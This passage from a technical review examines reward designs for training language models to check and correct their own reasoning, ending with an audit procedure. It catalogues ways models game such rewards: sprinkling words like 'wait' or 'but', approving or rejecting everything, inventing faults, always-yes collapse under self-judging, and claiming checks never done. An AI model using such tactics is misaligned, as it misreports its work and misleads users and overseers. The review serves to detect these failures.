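The last two rows differ only in the reflection reward, which added 4.8 points of accuracy. It also made responses about 40% longer, and the extra text could have helped whether or not it contained checks. When Deng and colleagues tracked the run with the original length reward, accuracy began to fall only after responses had shrunk below about 70% of their starting length. With the reflection reward, responses ended at 72% of their starting length. The reflection reward may have worked mainly by keeping responses from becoming too short. Training a model with the length reward alone and stopping when its responses reached the same length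 would test this.

Another of their experiments suggests that the gain did not come from reconsidering a finished answer. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to find the first point where each trace stated an answer that Qwen judged correct. They then cut the trace there and had the trained model write its final answer. This removed 19% of the tokens, but accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 81.5%, so about 4 of the 4.8 points remained without the later text. The shortened traces may still include some corrections, because Qwen could let a trace run past an answer that it recognized as wrong. They would also include any checks that the trained model made before reaching an answer.

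The paper combines the reward with a second method, in which a small model cuts responses at the first answer during training and GRPO learns from both the original and the shortened versions. The combination reduced response length by 36%, with accuracy at 80.7%. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods are "inherently at odds", because the cutting penalizes reflection after an answer while the reward "indiscriminately encourages reflection".

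The reflection reward is easy to satisfy. A 1,000-token response needs only five well-spaced uses of the four words, and one of them, "but", occurs in most mathematical arguments anyway. Deng and colleagues report how often the words appeared but not how many errors the model corrected.

### Paying for words that come with progress

In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) make it harder for a model to earn reward just by using reflective phrases. They train models for creative writing, where no program can check an answer, so they use a reference text, an example of a good response, instead. After each step of the reasoning trace, they measure the probability the model assigns to the reference text, given the prompt and the reasoning so far. A step counts as a productive reflection if it contains a word or phrase such as "wait", "but" or "let me think" and raises that probability.

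If a trace has *n* productive reflections, then

reflection reward = tanh(*n* / 2)

The tanh function rises steeply at first and then flattens. One productive reflection earns 0.46, two earn 0.76, three earn 0.91 and four earn 0.96, so a model gains little by adding more. A second component ranks the responses sampled for the same prompt by how probable the reference text is after each whole response. The best gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

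total reward = 0.3 × rank + 0.7 × reflection reward

With these weights, the first productive reflection adds 0.32 to the reward, slightly more than the 0.30 difference between the best and worst responses in the group. Responses to mathematics problems in the training mix are rewarded only for a correct answer, so the reflection reward applies only to writing.

Linking the words to progress rules out reflections that leave the reference text no more probable, but cheap ways of earning the reward remain:

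- A useful step usually makes the reference text more probable by itself, so the model can collect the reward by adding "wait" to a step that it would have written anyway.
- The count ignores how much the probability rises. Jiang and colleagues argue that this prevents the model from exploiting fluctuations, but it also means that a tiny fluctuation counts in full. If an empty step has an even chance of raising the probability slightly, six empty steps earn about 0.84 on average.
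- Steps that lower the probability cost nothing. A model could write a bad idea, retract it with "but wait" and earn a count for returning to where it started.

Jiang and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 20,000 reasoning traces, then trained it with reinforcement learning (GRPO) for 26 steps on 1,165 writing tasks and 509 mathematics problems. The model's average score on six measures, including MATH-500, rose from 52.6 to 55.2 after fine-tuning and to 57.2 after reinforcement learning. They also tried each component of the reward separately.

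| Training | HelloBench, completion | HelloBench, generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 38.7 | 42.0 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| Reflection reward only | 33.7 | 46.6 | 68.6 | 77.0 |
| Rank only | 38.9 | 41.6 | 71.3 | 77.2 |
| Both | 38.9 | 49.8 | 72.9 | 78.2 |

With the reflection reward alone, the model scored lower on two of the four tests than it had before reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues warn that without the ranking component, a model may "optimize for the appearance of reasoning". Adding the reflection reward to the ranking raised one score by 8.2 points and two by 1 to 2 points, but did not raise the fourth. The largest gain is on a test where scores vary by about 10 points, so the evidence for a benefit is weak.

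Jiang and colleagues also scored only the final texts, using language models as judges. The scores can't be used to tell whether a better story came from a better initial plan or from a revision halfway through. Creative writing also has no wrong answer for a reflection to correct.

### Paying for a correct verdict

A different approach ignores the wording and rewards the model for judging a solution correctly. Liu and colleagues call their version RISE. At each training step, the model solves a batch of problems, and a program scores each solution:

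| Solution | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct answer in the required box | 1 |
| Wrong answer in the box | −0.5 |
| No boxed answer | −1 |

The software then puts some of these solutions into a new prompt that states the scoring rules, and the model writes a verdict made up of a critique and a predicted score. A correct prediction earns 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a missing one −1. PPO then updates the model on the solutions and verdicts together. By default, each batch has one verdict prompt for every eight problems. Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 base models on 8,523 problems from the harder levels of MATH and compared them with zero-RL models trained in the same way but without the verdicts.

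| Model | Problems solved, zero-RL | Problems solved, RISE | Correct verdicts, zero-RL | Correct verdicts, RISE | Calling every RISE solution wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| 3B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7B | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

The verdicts improved greatly, but the models' problem-solving accuracy rose by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. Most of the accuracy gain in the two larger models came from one benchmark, the small AMC competition set.

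The last column, calculated from the share of problems each RISE model solved, gives the most a model could score by rejecting every solution. The smallest RISE model does no better than this on average, and on AIME 2024 it does worse, with 85.0% correct verdicts when 97.1% of its answers were wrong. Its 75.9% on MATH-500 does show that it can tell right answers from wrong ones, because it solved 54.6% of those problems and neither constant verdict would score more than that. The zero-RL models were biased toward approving solutions. The smallest judged only 5.0% of its AIME solutions correctly, which suggests that it approved nearly all of them. Part of the improvement is therefore a shift from approving to rejecting. Liu and colleagues report only overall accuracy for each benchmark, which doesn't separate this shift from a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

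Two of their other experiments suggest that better verdicts did little to help the models solve problems. In one, they replaced the model's current solutions with ones collected earlier from a zero-RL model. Verdict accuracy dropped substantially, but the models solved about as many problems. In the other, they increased the number of verdict prompts. Verdicts kept improving, while problem solving rose, fell slightly and rose again. If the models solved more problems because their verdicts had improved, the two measures should move together.

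Liu and colleagues also searched the solutions for signs of self-checking, using "verify", "recheck" and three similar words. The share of solutions containing at least one of these words rose by about 1 percentage point in the two larger models and hardly at all in the smallest. RISE solutions that contained one were 1.7 to 6.5 points more accurate than the corresponding zero-RL solutions. This comparison doesn't hold the questions fixed, so the RISE models may have used the words on easier problems.

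In the RISE paper's example, the task is to find the smallest multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. The zero-RL model answers 222 and checks only that it is divisible by 2 and 3, overlooking the factor of 5. The RISE model answers 2,220 and confirms that the number ends in 0 and that its digits sum to a multiple of 3. This check is better because it would have rejected 222. But the RISE model's first answer was already right, so the example shows a better first attempt and a check that confirmed it.

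#### Training only on verdicts

Chen and colleagues rewarded their models for judging answers instead of solving problems. The models still answered questions during training, but only to produce answers to judge. A program marked each answer, and the model earned a reward when its verdict matched the program's. The researchers discarded malformed answers and questions that the model never answered correctly. They then built each batch with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that approved every answer would be right only half the time. The comparison models earned the usual reward for solving problems, with the same 17,000-problem training set, GRPO settings and 1,000 steps.

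| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | Reward for solving | Reward for verdicts | Alternating between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% (1,604 tokens) | 21.7% (1,227) | 22.7% |
| 3B | 28.5% (3,273 tokens) | 29.5% (1,936) | 29.4% |
| 7B | 38.9% (4,458 tokens) | 38.4% (1,152) | 40.3% |

The figures are average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with response length in brackets. Models trained only on verdicts solved about as many problems as models trained the ordinary way, using far fewer tokens. Alternating between the two rewards did slightly better than rewarding solving alone at every model size.

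At the smallest size, matching the comparison model is a modest achievement because ordinary training barely improved the model. Chen and colleagues had it answer each MATH-500 problem repeatedly and took the most common answer. It scored 52.2% before training, 54.2% after training on solving problems and 55.2% after training on verdicts.

The paper attributes the results to better self-verification, arguing that the model recognizes when its solution is probably wrong, checks at that point and skips redundant checks. Response lengths alone don't establish this. The main comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show whether verdict training shortened responses or solving-reward training lengthened them.

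Another possible explanation is that the verdict task trains the model to solve problems. The prompt gives the model a question and an answer, and the paper's notation separates the answer from the reasoning trace. A model that is given only "17 × 24 = 398" has no working to inspect, so its most reliable way to judge the answer is to multiply the numbers itself and compare. Rewarding verdicts would then improve first attempts for the same reason that the ordinary outcome reward does.

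The most direct evidence of error-catching in any of these studies comes from a test with planted mistakes. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on 1,545 problems into partial solutions that contained errors, and the models had to continue from there. The verdict-trained model reached the right answer clearly more often than the other two, and the solving-trained model did hardly better than the untrained one.

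At 7 billion parameters, the verdict-trained and solving-trained models solved almost the same share of ordinary problems, so this result suggests that verdict training specifically improved recovery from errors rather than general mathematical skill. However, Tsui found that planted errors are easier to notice than a model's own. A model can also succeed on this test by ignoring the flawed text and starting again. The test has no matching set of error-free partial solutions, so it can't show whether the model became more likely to abandon correct work.

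In the separate test of verdicts, on solutions by the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, the verdict-trained models were right 62.3%, 65.7% and 69.5% of the time, from smallest to largest. The solving-trained models were right 46.0%, 55.2% and 68.8% of the time, so the advantage of verdict training had almost disappeared at the largest size, 7 billion parameters.

#### Answer and verdict in one response

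Verdict prompts cost computing time. If a developer samples *k* solutions to each of *N* problems and has the model judge each solution *m* times, it has to write *N* × *k* × (1 + *m*) responses instead of *N* × *k*. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, avoid this by having the model write its reasoning, its answer and a verdict on the answer in a single response. The response earns one combined reward, provided that it keeps to the required format:

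| | Model calls its answer right | Model calls its answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 0.25 |

Pan and colleagues chose these values so that a right answer always earns more than a wrong one and only a right answer with a right verdict earns the full reward. The values also determine how sure a model should be before it approves an answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, then

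expected reward for approving = *p*

expected reward for rejecting = 0.5 × *p* + 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = 0.25 + 0.25 × *p*

Approving an answer has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is above one third, so a model that maximizes this reward would approve an answer it considers 60% likely to be wrong. RISE penalizes both kinds of wrong verdict on a boxed answer equally, which puts its threshold at one half. A model trained as in *FABSVer* is therefore lenient, and a user who wants warnings about doubtful answers would have to allow for that. The model also receives 0.25 for any wrong answer it labels wrong, so it can get some reward without trying on a problem it has no chance of solving.

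The method has another component. Pan and colleagues prove that GRPO's penalty for moving away from a fixed reference copy limits the reward:

average reward ≤ distance from the reference copy + a constant

The limit stops growing when the distance does, so they replace the reference copy with the current model from time to time, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero.

Pan and colleagues used the same base models and training problems as Liu and colleagues. They report better verdicts and better problem solving than existing methods at all three sizes, in 51% to 71% of the training time. The model writes its verdict after the answer, so the verdict can't repair the answer. Any improvement in problem solving would have to come from a change in the earlier reasoning, which could mean more checking or better first attempts. The new reference copies could also be responsible, since they let training continue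 for longer regardless of what is rewarded.

### Paying for a repair

Rewarding a successful correction comes closest to what developers want, because the model has to reach a right answer after a wrong one. *S2R* (2025), short for self-verifying and self-correcting reasoning, first uses supervised fine-tuning on solutions that alternate between attempts and checks, then applies one of two versions of reinforcement learning. The process-level version rewards each attempt and each check separately, while the outcome-level version rewards only the final answer.

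Suppose a model answers 398 to 17 × 24, judges that wrong, then answers 408 and judges that right. The outcome-level reward credits the whole response, including the mistake. The process-level reward credits both checks and the second answer, but not the first. If the model had approved 398 and stopped, the process-level reward would have penalized that check. The process-level reward is much more precise, but it also rewards approving a right first answer, so a model that is usually right can earn most of the reward for checks by approving everything.

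*S2R* reports that the process-level reward improved intermediate checks and suited models with weaker reasoning, while the outcome-level reward worked better for stronger ones. This may be because strong models benefit from freedom to make mistakes on the way to an answer, and step-by-step rewards discourage those mistakes.

In the headline result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 51.0% to 81.6% with about 3,100 fine-tuning examples. Little of this gain can be due to correcting errors alone. The same model reached 80.2% after fine-tuning on a similar amount of long reasoning traces, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* showed that its starting score depends heavily on the prompt.

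*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) rewards a model only for its reflections on failed tasks. After a failure, the model writes a comment on what went wrong and tries again with the comment in its prompt. If the second attempt succeeds, the model is rewarded for the words of the comment. The paper reports improvements of up to 34.7% in writing equations and 18.1% in calling software functions.

A useless comment can still earn a reward, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. If plain retries succeed 20% of the time, an empty comment earns the reward that often. GRPO reduces this problem by comparing several comments on the same failure. If a good comment raises the success rate to 50%, it will earn more than an empty one on average over many groups. The model can also earn the reward without finding the original error, by solving the problem in the comment and copying the result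 into the second attempt.

Because the first and second attempts are separate, measuring the accuracy of each can show whether training improved first tries or repairs. Testing whether the comment itself helps also requires second attempts made without one, as in the experiment by Weatherhead and colleagues.

However, the design doesn't require the model to notice its own errors, because the model reflects only after a program has told it that it failed. It also never reconsiders a right answer during training, so it can't change one to a wrong answer. In ordinary use, where nobody tells the model whether its answer is right, a model trained this way would still need another way to decide when to reflect.

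### What it takes to fake each reward

The table sets the designs side by side. The third column gives a cheap way to earn the reward without finding a mistake.

| Design | What earns the reward | How to earn it without catching an error | Evidence of real checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *REA-RL* | Avoiding a low density of four reflective words | Write "but" about every 225 tokens | Word density and accuracy, with no count of corrections |
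| *OPERA* | Reflective steps that make a reference text more probable | Add "wait" to steps that would have helped anyway | Scores for the finished text only |
| RISE | Predicting the score of one's own solution | Reject everything on hard problems | Verdict accuracy, which partly reflects a shift towards rejection |
| *Learning to Self-Verify* | A correct verdict, with right and wrong answers balanced | Solve the problem again and compare, which takes real work | Better recovery from planted errors than after training on solving |
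| *FABSVer* | A right answer and a right verdict in one response | Approve any answer with more than a one-in-three chance | Verdict accuracy |
| *S2R*, process-level | Each correct attempt and each correct check | Approve everything when first answers are usually right | Comparison with the outcome-level reward |
| *Reflect, Retry, Reward* | A comment after which a failed task succeeds | Write anything and rely on a lucky retry | Success on second attempts after known failures |

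## Detecting and preventing checks that do no work

A model rewarded for judging its own answers may approve everything it writes. Rewarding it for finding faults can instead teach it to invent them. Developers can anticipate both failures from how the reward is calculated, and measure them during training.

### Why approving everything can pay best

Suppose a model solves 80% of its problems, and a developer pays it 1 for each correct verdict on its own answer and 0 for each wrong one. If it always says "correct", it earns 0.80 on average. Now suppose it really checks, catching 70% of its wrong answers and passing 75% of its right ones. It then earns

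0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.60 + 0.14 = 0.74

so training favors the empty check. Real checking pays better only if the model catches more wrong answers than it rejects right ones:

(1 − *a*) × error recall > *a* × false-alarm rate

Here *a* is the share of problems the model solves, error recall is the share of wrong answers it calls wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers it calls wrong. In the example, 0.14 is less than 0.20. If the model solved only 70% of its problems, the two sides would be 0.21 and 0.175, and the real check would earn more. The break-even point is about 74%, so a model can lose its incentive to check as it gets better at solving problems.

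Balanced accuracy, the average of error recall and the share of right answers passed, reverses the order. The real checker scores 0.725, and the empty one, which approves everything, scores 0.50. A developer can reward balanced accuracy by having the model judge equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as Chen and colleagues did in their verdict training. Error recall identifies the empty check more directly, at 70% for the real checker and 0% for the empty one. As in the planted-error tests, it should be reported with the false-alarm rate.

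*FABSVer* training rewards an answer and a verdict on it together. Early in training, all three models tended to call every answer correct, so the reward for verdicts rose only because the answers improved. Pan and colleagues call this free-riding. Once the answers stopped improving quickly, the verdicts began to improve separately. The researchers infer that the models then had to learn to recognize errors to increase their reward.

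Their final results show how little verdict accuracy can reveal. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on five test sets. The last column, calculated from the share of problems solved, shows the best score the model could get by always giving the same verdict.

| Test set | Problems solved | Correct verdicts | Best constant verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.4% | 88.3% | 77.4% (approve all) |
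| AMC 2023 | 53.1% | 76.9% | 53.1% (approve all) |
| OlympiadBench | 41.0% | 70.1% | 59.0% (reject all) |
| AIME 2024 | 13.8% | 85.8% | 86.2% (reject all) |
| Minerva | 35.4% | 47.5% | 64.6% (reject all) |

The model clearly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones on the first three sets. On AIME, its 85.8% accuracy is no better than it would get by rejecting every answer, and on Minerva its accuracy is far worse than that. Overall accuracy also leaves uncertainty about error recall, the share of wrong answers the model catches. On MATH-500, the model must have caught at least 48% of its errors, because with fewer it could not have reached 88.3% even by accepting every right answer. On Minerva, error recall could be anywhere from 19% to 74%.

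### When the model's verdict is the reward

In these examples, a program can check the verdict against the right answer. Many tasks have no such program. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied training in which a language model's verdicts are the reward. The experiments used Cohere's 7-billion-parameter model Command R7B and prompts with several explicit requirements. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response has exactly three bullet points. A judge model answered each question, and a response received more reward the more of its checklist it satisfied.

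The model's score on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, rose from 73.9% to 84.2% with GPT-OSS-20B as a separate judge. When the model instead judged its own responses while training continued to change it, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. The researchers call this an always-yes collapse, in which the judge says yes to nearly every question whether or not the response meets the requirement.

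Dash and colleagues give two causes. One is shared bias, since the model may be most overconfident when judging the kinds of responses it writes most readily. The other is that the same weights write the responses and judge them. With a separate judge, the model can raise its reward only by writing responses that the judge already scores highly. When the model judges itself, a training update can also raise the reward by making its verdicts more lenient, and the objective does not favor better responses over more lenient verdicts.

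In another of their runs, the judge was a copy of the starting model that stayed fixed during training, and the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, almost exactly where it began. The judge had the same biases as the writer, which seems to have been enough to prevent improvement but not to cause a collapse. The decline in the other run probably came from changing the judge along with the writer, although the two runs differed in length.

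To stabilize self-judging, the researchers combined three measures:

- The model answers each checklist question several times, and the share of yes votes determines the result. This reduces the effect of a single careless verdict.
- The model also trains as a judge on examples with known labels, and on its own recent responses where the votes were clear. It treats a question as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes were yes, and as failed if at most 37.5% were.
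- The objective includes a penalty for yes votes on responses that failed at least one question. It applies only to questions that received at least one yes.

| Training | Steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.9% |
| Own verdicts, no stabilizers | 400 | 55.1% |
| Labeled examples, 3 votes, strong penalty | 100 | 74.8% |
| Labeled examples, 3 votes, weaker penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| Recent responses added | 100 | 76.3% |
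| Recent responses added, 8 votes | 100 | 77.0% |
| Separate judge, GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |

The stabilized runs improved on the starting model, but they lasted only 100 steps and the collapse was measured at step 400, so they don't show that the stabilizers would prevent collapse in a longer run. The differences between these runs are also small. Going from 3 votes to 8 improved the result by about four of the 541 prompts. Using a separate judge led to a much larger improvement, even though the judge passed about 28% of unmet requirements in a test of its accuracy. A lenient judge can still be useful if training can't make it more lenient.

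Longer runs will probably cause trouble. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes an experiment in which every reward that models generated for themselves collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps. In one run that rewarded agreement with the majority answer, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. According to the review, stabilizers with no outside signal only delay the collapse. Adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented it when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. The labeled examples in *Soft-SVeRL* also provide an outside signal, which may make them the most important of the three measures.

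### Second attempts that change nothing

Developers saw a similar failure before the "aha moment" made self-correction a popular subject. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues had Google's Gemini models answer a problem, then told them, whether or not the answer was right, that there might be an error and asked for a second attempt. Before it was trained to self-correct, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on MATH-500 at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second, because it changed far more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

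Supervised fine-tuning on examples of correction mostly taught the model to keep its first answer. In the clearest case, the first and second attempts both scored 55.0%, and the second attempt fixed no wrong answers and spoiled no right ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct second attempt was then tried. It improved both attempts but did not increase the second attempt's advantage, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers.

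This reward doesn't favor self-correction, because the model gets the same reward whether it solves the problem at once and copies the answer or makes an error and repairs it. Kumar and colleagues point out that the two strategies are equally good on the training problems, but only the second generalizes to problems that the model gets wrong at first.

Their response, called SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, they reward the second attempt but heavily penalize any change in the first, which keeps the first attempts, with their mistakes, close to those of the starting model. The model can then earn more only by improving on them. In the second stage, they reward both attempts and add a bonus for progress:

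bonus = *α* × (second attempt's reward − first attempt's reward)

They recommend a value of *α* above 1. The table compares the rewards for *α* = 2.

| First attempt, then second | Second attempt rewarded alone | SCoRe's second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 3 |
| Right, wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |

The bonus gives the model more reward for correcting a wrong answer than for keeping a right one, and the model is penalized for changing a right answer to a wrong one. However, this also creates an incentive to write a wrong first answer on purpose and then fix it. There is no clear sign of this in the results. First-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, slightly below the 61.8% the model reached when trained on single attempts.

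SCoRe's second attempts scored 64.4%, 4.4 points higher than its first attempts. The paper's headline figure is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Most of this improvement, 14.4 points, came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. It did so on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%. The share of problems on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, that share rose more, from 7.9% to 15.2%.

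Removing the first stage cut the gain on MATH-500 from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6. Both parts seem to help, but the evidence for either is modest because each difference is about ten problems out of 500.

### Invented faults

If the reward penalizes criticism too little, a model can learn to report faults that don't exist. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites two examples. In one, Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model less inclined to agree with users, rewarding it for correct true-or-false verdicts. The share of true statements that it called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%. In the other, Zhan and colleagues trained models to debug code with rewards based only on automatic tests of the result, and the models learned to report bugs in code that was already correct.

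A model can score a proof correctly while citing an error that isn't there. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to judge mathematical proofs, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The reward depended on how close its score was to a human expert's. If a proof divides by zero in its third line, a model that scores it 0 because of an error that isn't there in the fifth line gets the full reward.

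The DeepSeek researchers added a second judgement, which they call meta-verification. Experts graded the first judge's criticisms, and the researchers used these grades to train a second judge to decide whether each reported fault exists and whether it justifies the score. They then multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's result, so a correct score with an invented fault earned nothing. On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. The second judge both supplied the training reward and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may come from the first judge learning what the second accepts.

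Shao and colleagues next trained a model to write proofs and assess its own work. Without this training, it tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. They weighted the proof at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24, and counted the self-assessment only if its score was accurate and its criticisms were sound.

| Separate judge's score for the proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
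|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds no fault and gives 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Reports a fatal flaw and gives 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | Finds no fault and gives 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Reports the real flaw and gives 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Reports an invented flaw and gives 0 | 0 |

The rewards in the table follow from the paper's formula if the second judge gives full marks to sound assessments and none to unsound ones. They are higher for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and highest for repairing it. The reward still depends on the separate judge, so an answer earns full marks if both models miss its flaw.

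The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, according to mathematicians who graded its proofs. It used heavy computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each proof. Shao and colleagues also report that when the system didn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its proofs, but they give no error recall or false-alarm rate. They also report no run without the second judge, so the competition results don't show how much the second judgement contributed.

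### Claims of checks that never took place

Approving a wrong answer is different from reporting a check that never took place, such as writing "I ran the tests and they pass" without running any. None of these training studies provides a solid case of a model reporting a check it never did. The proof-writing model in *DeepSeekMath-V2* approved flawed proofs, but it may have checked them badly instead of not at all. Chen and colleagues call most self-checking in reasoning models "fake verification", meaning that it hardly affects the final answer.

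To show that a model claims checks it did not do, a researcher would need a record of its actions, such as its calls to a program, to compare with its claims. Written mathematics rarely provides such a record, because a model can do some of the calculation internally. To attribute these false claims to the reward, the researcher would also have to show that they became more common during training.

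### An audit for empty checks

The following steps test a model that already checks its work or is being trained to. They require a set of problems with known answers that the developer never uses for rewards.

1. **Give the model wrong solutions, its own and other models'.** Choose problems that it solves on some attempts and fails on others. Stop each attempt where it first states an answer, and collect wrong and right attempts at the same problem. Do the same with another model's attempts. Present each one both as the model's own unfinished response and as someone else's work, then let it continue. The attempts should come from the current version of the model, because Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning made a model better at correcting a fixed set of old attempts and worse at correcting its new ones. Finished wrong answers are unsuitable, since by definition the model never corrected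 them.

Checking is performative when the model catches errors in someone else's text but misses the same errors in its own. Tsui found 179.5% more correction phrases when errors in school-level word problems appeared in a user's message than when they appeared in the model's own text. For this reason, *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes that the model review its work in a separate session, though the paper doesn't measure the effect directly. If the model misses the errors in both cases, it may lack the knowledge to recognize them.

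2. **Measure error recall and false alarms.** Report them separately for the model's own solutions and for other models' solutions. With 200 wrong solutions, an error recall of 70% has a margin of about 6 points either way. Have people read a sample of the criticisms, and count an error as caught only if the fault that the model names is real.

If a model rejects correct and incorrect work at about the same rate, its verdicts carry no information about correctness, however careful they sound. Low rates for both suggest that it approves automatically, and high rates suggest that it rejects automatically. If it flags most incorrect work but many of the faults it names don't exist, it has learned to produce criticism without finding the error.

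3. **Remove the check and compare accuracy.** Cut the trace after the first candidate answer, have the model give its final answer, and compare this with the answer from the full trace. Report the comparison separately for right and wrong first answers. In the example at the start, a model that repaired half of the errors it caught would gain 7 points (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5), minus the right answers it spoiled. Remove every check of a result together, since one may duplicate another.

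Performative checking doesn't correct wrong first answers. If accuracy does improve, the check may only have given the model more room to calculate, so the comparison should include a fresh attempt of the same length. If the verdict comes after the final answer, as in *FABSVer*, removing it can't change the answer, but you can test whether the verdicts help to choose among several answers. Chen and colleagues added a 1.5-billion-parameter model's verdicts to a majority vote on MATH-500. This raised accuracy by 1.2 points when the model had been trained to give verdicts and lowered it by 1.2 points when it had been trained only on solving.

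4. **Track phrases against repairs during training.** For each saved version, record the rate of reflective phrases, the share of its answers that it approves, and the share of wrong first answers that it repairs. Repeat the error-recall test on newly sampled mistakes.

If the phrases become more common or the reward rises while repairs and error recall stay flat, training is probably producing empty checks. Another warning sign is an approval rate that climbs towards 100% while the model still solves only 80% of the problems. The reward alone can't reveal this problem, since it also rises when a judge accepts more errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) includes a proof that no correction based only on the information recorded during training can guarantee fewer accepted errors while preserving right answers. Developers therefore need to keep measuring against the problems they left out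 of the reward.
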